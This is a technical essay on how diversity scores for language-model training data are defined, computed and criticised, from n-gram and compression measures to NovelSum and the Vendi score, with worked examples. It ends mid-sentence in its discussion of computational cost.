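# Diversity scores for training data, and whether more diverse data improves generalisation

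## What a diversity score measures and what it is used for

A diversity score is a number meant to measure how varied a set of training examples is. Developers of language models use such scores mainly to choose training data. They start with a pool (the full collection of candidate examples) and a budget (the number of examples or tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that they may select). They then look for a high-scoring subset of the pool that fits the budget. Researchers also use the scores to compare existing datasets and to predict how well a model will do after training on them. Most of this work is based on the belief that varied data produce models that generalise, meaning that they handle inputs that were not in their training data.

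### How a model learns from examples

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first version of their open Swiss language models learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of an instruction and a response. For example, Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, pairs the question of how many legs a spider has with the answer that it has eight. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, because its corpus contains lists of questions. After fine-tuning on enough of these pairs, it tends to answer instead.

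The objective is the same in both stages. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training should raise the probability of "jumps". The loss measures how far the model is from doing this well. It adds up, over all the tokens of a text, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

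$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that assigns every token equal probability has a loss of 10.37 on each token. If the next token is "jumps" and a model gave it a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Two nearly identical examples move the weights in nearly the same direction, which is one intuitive reason to doubt that the second is worth including in a training set of limited size.

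To find near-identical examples, a developer needs a way to compare texts. Most current scores rely on embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. For example, "How do I bake bread?" should be near "Give me a recipe for a loaf" and far from "Prove that 7 is prime". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71. Cosine similarity is older than modern embeddings. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on word counts, where it shows how similar two documents are in vocabulary.

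Whether a model generalises depends on the test data. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ in kind. For a model fine-tuned on the sums in a school textbook, unseen sums from the same textbook are an in-distribution test, and a request to find the flaw in a geometric proof is an out-of-distribution test. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude from the literature that the quality of training data mainly helps in-distribution generalisation, while its diversity mainly helps out-of-distribution generalisation. If they are right, an experiment that uses only in-distribution tests could easily miss the benefit of diversity.

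### Diversity belongs to a set

Diversity depends on how the examples in a dataset relate to one another, so a single example cannot be diverse, though it can be correct or hard. People often confuse diversity with other properties of a dataset. Two invented sets of instructions help to distinguish them.

Set A contains 1,000 pairs. Every instruction asks for the sum of two two-digit numbers, and every response is right. Set B contains six pairs:

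- Translate "good morning" into French. Response: "Bonne nuit."
- Name the capital of Australia. Response: "Sydney."
- Write a rhyming couplet about rain. Response: "Rain is a kind of weather."
- Write Python code that prints the numbers 1 to 5. Response: "print(1-5)"
- Suggest a polite way to decline an invitation. Response: "No."
- Explain why the sky is blue. Response: "It reflects the sea."

Set A is far larger than Set B but far less diverse, so diversity is not the same as size. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), a study of variety in linguistic training data, notes that diversity usually rises as a dataset grows but can also be raised while the size stays fixed. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, observe that adding data generally cannot lower diversity if diversity means the number of categories present,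 but may well lower it if diversity means an even spread across them. Ten thousand more sums would still leave Set A with one kind of task. Adding them to Set B would keep all its kinds of task, but sums would far outnumber the rest and the spread would be less even.

Diversity is also different from quality. A quality score rates each example on its own, and on any sensible rating Set A would score very high and Set B very low. A model fine-tuned on Set B would be trained on six kinds of task, with a bad response to each. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, calls the two properties orthogonal, which is right by definition, but in practice they can conflict. A strict quality filter may remove rare styles and subjects along with the errors, and a search for unusual examples may bring the errors back in.

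Difficulty is also distinct from diversity. Replacing the sums in Set A with multiplications of twelve-digit numbers would make the set much harder but barely more varied. Difficulty also depends on the learner, since the same example can produce a high loss in a weak model and a low one in a strong model.

Diversity is most easily confused with coverage, which is how well the selected examples represent every region of the pool. If half the pool were questions about cooking, Set B would leave that half unrepresented, even though its six members are about as unlike one another as six instructions can be. If the pool contained only two-digit sums, a few members of Set A would cover it almost completely, with next to no diversity. A procedure that spreads its choices as far apart as possible can therefore pick quite different examples from one that represents the whole pool. Many writers don't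 separate the two ideas; Havrilla and colleagues, for example, use both "self-similarity" and "coverage" to explain what diversity is.

### What researchers have meant by "diverse"

The diversity discussed so far is diversity of tasks, but researchers have also used the word for many other properties. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. In 58 cases the creators meant the content of the examples, such as their language or vocabulary. They meant the source of the data in 26 cases, the subject area in 18, the people represented in 16, and the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data in two. Creators explicitly justified the need for diversity in only about 53 per cent of the datasets.

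Diversity is also measured inconsistently in research on language processing. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 300 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found that only about 60 per cent quantified it. Those papers used roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Most of them endorsed diversity without saying why. The survey compares this with ecology half a century ago, when Hurlbert complained that species diversity had acquired so many definitions that it had become a "nonconcept".

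Loose use of the word "diversity" makes claims about datasets hard to check. Nguyen and Ploeger cite an evaluation dataset that its creators said covered a diverse range of genres, but that later critics called "hardly diverse". Without an agreed measure, nobody can tell who is right or how much confidence a good result on that dataset justifies. Nguyen and Ploeger also object to the habit of claiming "instruction diversity" after measuring only how much the instructions differ in meaning, because a set can cover many topics and still be written in one style or by one group of people.

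These critics propose stating which kind of diversity is meant and then measuring it. The statement has to be fairly specific. Several of these papers adopt a scheme that Stirling published in 2007, which splits diversity into variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of categories, so instructions on ten topics have more variety than instructions on five. Balance is how evenly the examples are spread across the categories, so 100 examples on each of three topics are more balanced than 280, 10 and 10. Disparity is how different the categories are, so cookery, contract law and chess have more disparity than bread, cakes and biscuits. One dataset can easily rank above another on one component and below it on a second, so combining them into a single score means weighting one against another, whether or not the score's inventors intended this.

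The call for definitions has had limited effect. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), a recent comparison of such measures, still finds that papers on diversity do not always state clearly which definition they use. Nguyen and Ploeger also acknowledge a risk in measuring diversity. Once a score exists, people will maximise it, which can make a dataset more diverse but its texts less relevant to the task.

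### The argument for selecting diverse data

Advocates of diverse selection seldom state their full argument. They need four premises to get from "this subset has the highest score" to "a model trained on it will generalise better".

1. The score captures real variety. This is less safe than it sounds. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 scores that all work on embeddings, among them the widely used Vendi score, and such scores can differ substantially on the same data. They cannot all be tracking one property.
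2. That variety causes better generalisation. It is not enough that varied datasets happen to produce good models. The variety itself has to do the work, and it has to be variety of a kind that matters for the test. A wider range of topics may do nothing for a model that will face only harder arithmetic.
3. Selecting for the score beats a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Variety could be extremely valuable and this premise could still fail, because a random sample from a varied pool is already varied and costs nothing to compute.
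4. Nothing more valuable is lost. The budget is fixed, so every unusual example displaces another one. If the displaced examples were more accurate, or closer to what users ask for, the gain in variety may not pay for them.

The evidence from fine-tuning, pretraining and controlled experiments has to be judged against these four premises.

### Correlation and cause

Much of that evidence takes the form of a correlation. Researchers build a number of datasets, compute a diversity score for each, train a model on each, test the models, and ask whether the score and the test results rise together. Two coefficients are in common use, and both run from -1 to 1. Pearson's measures how close the points come to lying on a straight line. For scores $x_i$ and test results $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ it is

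$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. If five datasets have diversity scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the models trained on them get 50, 51, 52, 53 and 70 per cent of the test questions right, the orderings match exactly and Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is about 0.80, because the last point lies well off the line through the other four. Someone who only wants to pick the best of several datasets needs only the ordering.

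Neither coefficient shows that diversity produced the results. The more diverse datasets may also have had longer responses or fewer mistakes, or been more similar to the test. Su and colleagues object to validating a diversity score by its correlation with performance because the score may reflect something else that helps the model. Zhao and colleagues add that a model's results can improve because it has learned a shortcut, a superficial pattern that happens to give the right answers.

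Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out such explanations by holding other factors equal in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built 53 fine-tuning datasets of exactly 10,000 examples each, removed anomalous examples from the pool beforehand and used no quality filter in the selection. They therefore take the performance of the resulting models to reflect diversity directly. This conclusion is too strong, because equal size rules out only one other explanation, and leaving out a quality filter does not make the datasets equal in quality. The 53 datasets also came from a small number of selection methods, each run several times, and a method that favours outliers may select harder or stranger requests as well as more varied ones.

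*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports 189 training runs of very small models on 63 mixtures of text, each containing 100,000 words but drawn from a different number of children. Each doubling of the number of children was associated with a fall of roughly 0.09 bits per word in the loss on unseen text, but there was no clear effect on the main test of grammar. The number of children accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in prediction across datasets, whereas a statistic based on word frequencies accounted for 93 per cent, so the number of children may partly be a proxy for the words they contributed. The paper cautions that these relationships do not establish cause and effect.

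## Scores built from words, clusters and distances

Whether a diversity score captures real variety depends on what it measures. The simplest scores count repeated words and phrases. Others sort examples into categories or measure the distances between their embeddings. In the formulas below, $S$ is the selected set, $P$ is the pool, and $|S|$ and $|P|$ are their sizes. The distance between the embeddings of examples $x$ and $y$ is $d(x, y)$, usually cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity.

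### Words

The type-token ratio is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose a dataset consists of "Add 3 and 4" and "Add 3 and 5", with each word or digit as one token. Five of its eight tokens are different, so the ratio is 0.625. The same calculation works for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts of a dataset into one string and add up the shares of distinct n-grams for n from 1 to 4:

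$$\text{n-gram diversity} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

For the two sums the shares are 0.63, 0.71, 0.83 and 1, which gives 3.17 out of a possible 4.

Both scores tend to fall as a text gets longer, because, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains, each further token is less likely to be a new one. A common correction, vocd-D, computes the type-token ratio on random samples of $k$ tokens, for several values of $k$, and finds the number $D$ for which this curve fits the results best:

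$$\text{ratio}(k) = \frac{D}{k}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2k}{D}} - 1\right)$$

Yang and colleagues correct the plain type-token ratio by drawing 30 tokens from each example, computing the ratio for each, and averaging the results. This average doesn't compare examples with each other. A dataset they made by copying a single example 10,000 times scored 0.887, slightly above the 0.870 for 10,000 examples drawn at random from their pool. The copied dataset also scored higher on vocd-D, where a larger $D$ means a richer vocabulary, at 121 versus 97.

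The compression ratio compares examples with one another. Shaib and colleagues join the texts into one file, compress it with the program gzip and divide the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive data shrink more and a high ratio means low diversity. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, so the order of the examples can affect the result. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but wrongly lists it as rising with diversity, when a file of 10,000 identical texts would have a very high ratio. A variant replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing. "Write a poem about rain" and "Draw a picture of snow" then become identical, so the variant measures repeated sentence patterns.

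Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a measure from machine translation based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in reference texts. It treats every example in turn as the text and all the others as its references, and averages the results. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \text{BLEU}(x,\; S \setminus \{x\})$$

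Lower Self-BLEU values mean more diversity. Shaib and colleagues describe a version that compares texts in pairs, so values from different papers may not be comparable. In either version, the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. For about 50,000 instructions, Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours, and left them out. They recommend the compression ratio as a quick substitute for most n-gram scores because it correlates well with them. It correlates only weakly with Self-BLEU, so they advise reporting both when the dataset is small enough to compute Self-BLEU.

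Token entropy measures how evenly a dataset uses its vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the share of all tokens that are token $i$, it is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The two sums above have an entropy of 2.25 bits. Copying the whole dataset ten times would leave every $p_i$ the same, so the entropy would stay at 2.25 bits while the type-token ratio fell to a tenth of its value. Entropy also gives common function words a large influence. Li and colleagues' related method for building datasets avoids this by counting only the distinct tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in their corpus. The more frequent tokens were mostly prepositions, articles, letters and numbers, and the rarer tokens tended to be names, loanwords or typing errors.

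### Categories

A score can also ignore wording and count kinds of example. This requires labels, and one way to get them is k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the pool's embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Partition entropy is the entropy of the selected set over the resulting $C$ clusters, where $p_c$ is the share of selected examples in cluster $c$:

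$$\text{partition entropy}(S) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy reaches its maximum, $\log_2 C$, when every cluster supplies the same number of examples. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 clusters, for which the maximum is 9.97 bits. A random sample of 10,000 examples scored 9.80, the value for an even spread over about 890 clusters. When they took the 10,000 examples with the greatest total distance from the others, the entropy was 6.52, the value for an even spread over about 90 clusters. The outlying examples evidently came from a small part of the pool.

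In Stirling's terms, partition entropy combines variety and balance but leaves out disparity, so a set split between a bread cluster and a cake cluster scores the same as one split between bread and contract law. It also does not measure differences within a cluster. Wu observes that a dataset can cover many topics and still contain duplicates within each, and partition entropy would not reveal them.

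Language models can supply labels that are easier to interpret. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, asked ChatGPT to describe the intentions behind each instruction in several public fine-tuning datasets, without giving it a list of permitted tags. It produced more than 100,000 different ones, many of them variants of each other. The researchers reduced them in four steps:

1. They dropped every tag that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
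2. They removed differences of capitalisation, punctuation and word ending, which left 7,157.
3. They embedded the tags and merged those with close meanings, such as "request for information" and "information request", which left 6,587.
4. They found tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and treated each such group as a single tag.

A dataset's diversity is then the share of the whole tag set that its instructions cover. The average number of tags per instruction is a separate measure of complexity. GPT-4 rated the tags as correct in 96 per cent of 2,000 sampled cases, and as consistent in meaning across instructions in 87 per cent of another 2,000.

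Tag coverage measures only variety. One instruction is enough to cover a tag, so large datasets have an advantage. The first cleaning step discards over 90 per cent of the raw tags. Many of these were noise, but the step also removes the tags for any truly rare kind of request, which is a drawback in a diversity score.

### Distances between embeddings

Scores based on distance need no categories. The most obvious is the average distance over all pairs of examples:

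$$\text{average distance}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|(|S|-1)} \sum_{x \in S} \sum_{\substack{y \in S \\ y \neq x}} d(x, y)$$

Yang and colleagues write this as a sum, without the fraction in front, but the values they report are clearly averages, such as 0.634 for a random sample of 10,000. Sums and averages rank sets of equal size in the same order. Sets with many distant pairs score higher, and close pairs have little influence on the score, which leads to some serious errors.

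The mean distance to the nearest neighbour depends only on the close pairs:

$$\text{nearest-neighbour distance}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \min_{\substack{y \in S \\ y \neq x}} d(x, y)$$

A high value means that no example has a near-copy in the set. However, duplicates can lower the score disproportionately. Yang and colleagues' random sample scored 0.606, while a set with half as many distinct examples (5,000, each included twice) scored 0.001.

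Cluster inertia applies k-means to the selected set itself and adds up the squared distances from each example's embedding $e(x)$ to the centre $\mu_c$ of its cluster:

$$\text{inertia}(S) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \; \sum_{x \in \text{cluster } c} \lVert e(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Inertia increases with the spread within clusters, so it depends heavily on the number of clusters. Yang and colleagues used 200 clusters. Their sets of 100 different examples, each repeated 100 times, had an inertia of zero because every distinct example could have its own cluster. A single example repeated 10,000 times also had an inertia of zero. The radius, the geometric mean of the standard deviations of the embeddings along each dimension, is a measure of spread that takes less compute.

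### Coverage of the pool

None of the distance scores refers to the pool, so they cannot measure coverage. The facility location function can. Its name comes from the problem of siting warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For each example in the pool, it takes the distance to the closest selected example, and it adds these distances up:

$$\text{facility location}(S) = \sum_{y \in P} \min_{x \in S} d(x, y)$$

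A lower summed distance is better. Many papers instead sum each pool example's similarity to its closest selected example, so higher is better. With cosine distance, the two versions add up to $|P|$, so they rank subsets in the same order from best to worst. Some papers confuse the two versions. Yang and colleagues print the formula with distances, but their reported values rise with coverage, from 125,000 for one example repeated 10,000 times to 299,000 for a random sample, so they must be summed similarities. From here on, facility location means the summed distance unless stated otherwise.

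The function gives higher scores to selections that sit close to the dense parts of the pool. A thousand similar questions about cooking contribute a thousand terms, while a single question about Etruscan grammar contributes one, so ignoring the Etruscan question lowers the score only slightly, however unusual it is.

The table shows whether a higher or lower value of each score means more diversity, and the work needed to compute the score for 10,000 examples from a pool of 396,000, the sizes that Yang and colleagues used.

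| Score | More diverse when | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, n-gram diversity, token entropy | higher | one pass through the text |
| Compression ratio (original / compressed) | lower | one pass through the text |
| Self-BLEU | lower | about 50 million pairs of texts |
| Tag coverage | higher | one language-model call per example |
| Partition entropy, 1,000 clusters | higher | 396 million distances per round of k-means |
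| Average distance | higher | about 50 million distances |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | higher | about 50 million distances |
| Cluster inertia, 200 clusters | higher | 2 million distances per round of k-means |
| Facility location (summed distance) | lower (better coverage) | about 4 billion distances |

Producing the embeddings usually takes longer than comparing them. Yang and colleagues needed almost two hours on eight GPUs to embed their pool.

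### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to combine distance with coverage. They reason that an example's difference from its close neighbours matters more than its difference from remote ones. They also argue that a given distance means more in some regions than in others: two programming questions may have very similar embeddings and still teach different things, because the region is so crowded. The score is

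$$\text{NovelSum}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} \; \sum_{\substack{y \in S \\ y \neq x}} \left(\frac{1}{r_x(y)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(y)^{\beta} \; d(x, y)$$

To compute it, take one selected example $x$ and proceed as follows.

1. Measure the distance $d(x, y)$ from $x$ to every other selected example $y$.
2. Multiply each distance by the density factor $\sigma(y)^{\beta}$. To find $\sigma(y)$, add up the distances from $y$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours in the whole pool and take the reciprocal. It is large where the pool is crowded.
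3. Rank the other selected examples by nearness to $x$. The nearest has rank $r_x(y) = 1$, the next has rank 2, and so on. Multiply each distance by $1/r_x(y)$ raised to the power $\alpha$.
4. Add up the results. The total is the "novelty" of $x$, and NovelSum is the sum of the novelties of all selected examples.

The standard settings are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 10$. With $\alpha = 0$ all neighbours have equal weight, and if $\beta$ is also 0 the score is the summed distance over all pairs. As $\alpha$ grows, the nearest neighbour eventually takes up most of the weight. At the standard $\alpha = 1$, in a set of 10,000, the nearest neighbour has about 10 per cent of the total weight and the nearest 100 together have a little over half. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the density of the pool scales the distances. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 the score in effect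 measures each distance in units of the typical spacing around $y$.

The density factor rests on the debatable assumption that a crowded region of the pool is rich in distinct problems, as Yang and colleagues suppose for mathematics and code. A region may also be crowded because somebody generated thousands of instructions from one template, and NovelSum increases the distances there too. If the pool contains enough exact copies of an example, the sum in step 2 is zero and the factor is undefined, so duplicates have to be removed first. The factor also makes the score depend on the pool, so the same 10,000 examples can score differently in a different pool.

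### Six requests on a line

A small example shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose a pool contains five recipe requests, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a chess problem at position 12. We compare two ways to choose three items. The subset {0, 4, 12} includes the recipe requests at either end, while {1, 3, 12} includes two from nearer the middle.

The distances within the first subset are 4, 8 and 12, with an average of 8. Those within the second are 2, 9 and 11, with an average of 7.33, so the first subset scores better on average distance. Facility location adds up the distance from each unselected request to the closest selected one, and a lower total is better. For the first subset, the unselected requests are at 1, 2 and 3, and their distances are 1, 2 and 1, a total of 4. For the second, they are at 0, 2 and 4, and each distance is 1, a total of 3, so the second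 subset scores better on facility location.

| Score | {0, 4, 12} | {1, 3, 12} | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 8 | 7.33 | {0, 4, 12} |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 5.33 | 4.33 | {0, 4, 12} |
| Cluster inertia, two clusters | 8 | 2 | {0, 4, 12} |
| Partition entropy, recipes and chess as clusters | 0.92 | 0.92 | neither |
| Facility location | 4 | 3 | {1, 3, 12} |
| NovelSum, α = 1, β = 0 | 32 | 28.5 | {0, 4, 12} |
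| NovelSum, α = 1, β = 0.5, K = 2 | 15.13 | 15.51 | {1, 3, 12} |

The density factor narrowly reverses NovelSum's ranking of the subsets, because it gives more weight to distances to requests in the crowded middle. Without it, the recipe at 0 in the first subset has a novelty of 4 + 12/2 = 10, the one at 4 has 4 + 8/2 = 8, and the chess problem has 8 + 12/2 = 14, for a total of 32. With two neighbours for the density calculation, the summed distances in step 2 are 3 for the recipes at 0 and 4, 2 for those at 1 and 3, and 17 for the chess problem. Since $\beta$ is 0.5, NovelSum divides every distance to a request by the square root of that request's sum. The distance from the chess problem to the recipe at 4 becomes 8/√3, or 4.62, but its distance to the recipe at 3 becomes 9/√2, or 6.36. It is unclear whether the definition ranks neighbours before or after applying the density factor. Yang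 and colleagues' description of their implementation ranks them afterwards, which lowers the first subset's score from 15.13 to 14.94 in this example but does not change the order.

The first subset contains a wider range of recipes, while the second leaves no recipe request far from a selected one. Which subset is more diverse therefore depends on how diversity is measured.

### What the scores depend on

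Every score that uses embeddings depends on the model that produced them. Yang and colleagues used two open language models, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The average distance in a random sample from their pool was 0.634 with LLaMA's embeddings and 0.230 with Qwen's, so a value can't be interpreted without knowing the model. The choice of model can also change how datasets rank. Among samples from five sources of instructions, WizardLM had the lowest average distance with LLaMA's embeddings, but with Qwen's, Alpaca had the lowest and WizardLM was in the middle.

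The choice of embedding model also affects how useful a score is. When Qwen was the fine-tuned model, NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.90 with Qwen embeddings and 0.64 with embeddings from BERT-base, an older and much smaller model. When LLaMA was the fine-tuned model, the correlations were 0.97 with its own embeddings and 0.90 with BERT-base's. Yang and colleagues suggest embedding the data with the model that will be trained. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, a dataset's diversity depends on which model is trained on it.

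Scores based on tokens similarly depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Li and colleagues note that the vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3. The highest possible token entropy therefore rose from about 15 bits to about 17.

Text length distorts many of the lexical scores. Shaib and colleagues found a compression ratio of 2.62 for a sample of news articles averaging about 450 words, and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. The effect is large enough to change how datasets rank. Of five instruction datasets, Dolly had the lowest compression ratio and so appeared the most diverse, with Open Assistant third. When the researchers controlled for length, Open Assistant came first and Dolly third. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Li and colleagues include average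 length itself among their diversity measures, although a set of long, identical responses would score well on it.

Text length is still a problem when scores use embeddings. Yang and colleagues embedded only the first 256 tokens of each example to keep long texts from biasing the results, so two examples that differ only after that point count as identical.

A diversity score can measure the instructions or the responses. Lu and colleagues tag only the instructions. A thousand yes-or-no questions on different subjects would therefore cover many tags, even though the only responses would be "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues consider it more natural to measure the responses, because fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on response tokens. In their experiments with fixed-size datasets, a wider range of tokens in the responses was associated with better models, and a wider range in the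 instructions with worse ones.

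## The Vendi score, and cases where diversity scores mislead

An average distance of 0.634 means little without a second dataset to compare it with. The Vendi score is easier to interpret because it is an effective number, meaning that a set scores *m* if it is as varied as *m* completely dissimilar items. Friedman and Dieng proposed it in *The Vendi Score* (2023) for evaluating datasets and the output of generative models. The name stands for "von Neumann diversity", because the formula comes from John von Neumann's work on entropy in quantum mechanics. The score has advantages over average distance, but it can still rank a less varied set above a more varied one.

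### From a similarity matrix to a count

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical examples, such as the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and compute it for every pair. For $n$ examples the results form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with 1s on its diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the resulting matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes.
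4. Compute the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues, using natural logarithms and counting $0 \ln 0$ as 0, and exponentiate it:

$$\text{Vendi}(S) = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Entropy is defined for shares of a whole, so the eigenvalues must add up to 1 and none can be negative. They add up to 1 because the eigenvalues of a matrix have the same total as its diagonal, which here consists of $n$ entries of $1/n$. None is negative as long as the similarity function is positive semidefinite, a condition that cosine similarity meets.

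Take four texts in two unrelated pairs: two requests for a bread recipe and two requests to prove that 7 is prime. Let $s$ be the similarity within each pair, and let the similarity between the pairs be 0. After step 2 the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s & 0 & 0 \\ s & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & s \\ 0 & 0 & s & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair contributes two eigenvalues, $(1+s)/4$ and $(1-s)/4$. If the texts in each pair are exact duplicates, $s$ is 1 and the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is $\ln 2$, so the score is 2, the number of distinct texts among the four. If $s$ is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.255 and the score is about 3.51, so each pair counts as about 1.75 texts. If $s$ is 0, the score is 4.

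Exponentiating a partition entropy likewise gives an effective number of clusters. But the Vendi score does not need clusters, and it accounts for disparity. A set split between bread and cakes scores lower than one split between bread and contract law, if the embeddings reflect the difference.

The Vendi score also detects repetition that average distance can miss. Friedman and Dieng scored nine sets of 2,500 molecules, eight from generative models and one from the original data. One model's set had the third-highest average dissimilarity, at 0.871, but by far the lowest Vendi score, at 251, while the other sets scored between 404 and 537. Its molecules were mostly unlike one another, but they included many clusters of identical or nearly identical ones. In their test on text, sets of five image captions by human writers scored 4.88 on average, while sets of five from a model using a standard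 search method scored only about three.

The count depends heavily on the similarity function. If the function gives low similarities to almost everything, every set looks diverse, and if it gives high similarities to almost everything, no set does. Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025), in *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, provide an unintended example of the second problem. They fine-tuned BERT on sets of 500 texts taken from the centre of a dataset, from its outskirts or at random from the whole of it. The average Vendi scores were 1.143, 1.160 and 1.151, so each set of 500 different texts counted as little more than one text. If every pair were equally similar, a score of 1.15 would require a similarity of about 0.99. Ba and colleagues found that higher scores went with lower accuracy, and conclude that the Vendi score fails to predict the quality of training data.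 But the experiment is a poor test of the measure, because the scores were so close together and average accuracy differed by only 1.3 percentage points between the three kinds of set.

### Hill numbers and the order of the score

Effective numbers come from ecology. In *Entropy and diversity* (2020), Leinster points out that there are eight species of great ape but that 99.99 per cent of all great apes are human, so in one sense there is effectively only one species. Ecologists express this with Hill numbers. If $p_i$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

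$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ determines how much rare species count. At order 0, every species counts equally, so $D_0$ is the number of species. The formula is undefined at order 1, but $D_q$ approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy as $q$ approaches 1. As $q$ grows without limit, $D_q$ approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common species.

Leinster compares a bird community in which one of four species dominates with a community of three equally common species. A similar comparison between two sets of 90 instructions shows how the order affects the score. The first set has 63 requests about recipes and nine each about chess, law and poetry. The second has 30 each about recipes, chess and law.

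| Order | 63, 9, 9 and 9 | 30, 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3 |
| infinity | 1.43 | 3 |

Only order 0 ranks the first set higher. Leinster regards no order as right or wrong, since scientists choose different ones for different purposes.

Hill numbers require known categories and ignore how similar the categories are. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) removed both limitations by replacing the shares $p_i$ with the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which gives a Vendi score of every order. They proved that the Vendi score equals the Hill number of the same order when any two items are either identical or completely dissimilar, because the nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares. Friedman and Dieng's original Vendi score has order 1.

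Low orders are useful for training data because they give weight to rare kinds of request, but they also give weight to trivial differences. At order 0 every nonzero eigenvalue counts in full, so two texts with a similarity of 0.99 count as two. Pasarkar and Dieng saw this trade-off when they removed a rare shape, about 1 per cent of the total, from a simulated sample of a molecule. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed substantially, while those of very low and very high order hardly changed. They recommend order 0.5 or 1 for finding a rare group among large and internally varied ones, and many instruction pools have this structure.

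They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates. Their reasoning is puzzling, because in a study of image generators they interpret a high infinite-order score as a sign of duplicates. That score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so a large group of copies should lower it.

### Cost and sample size

Finding the eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the dataset multiplies the work by eight. Building the matrix from $d$-dimensional embeddings adds a further $n^2 d$ steps, as Su and colleagues note. Friedman and Dieng describe a shortcut for cosine similarity. Scale each embedding to length 1 and write it as a column $\phi(x)$. The $d \times d$ matrix

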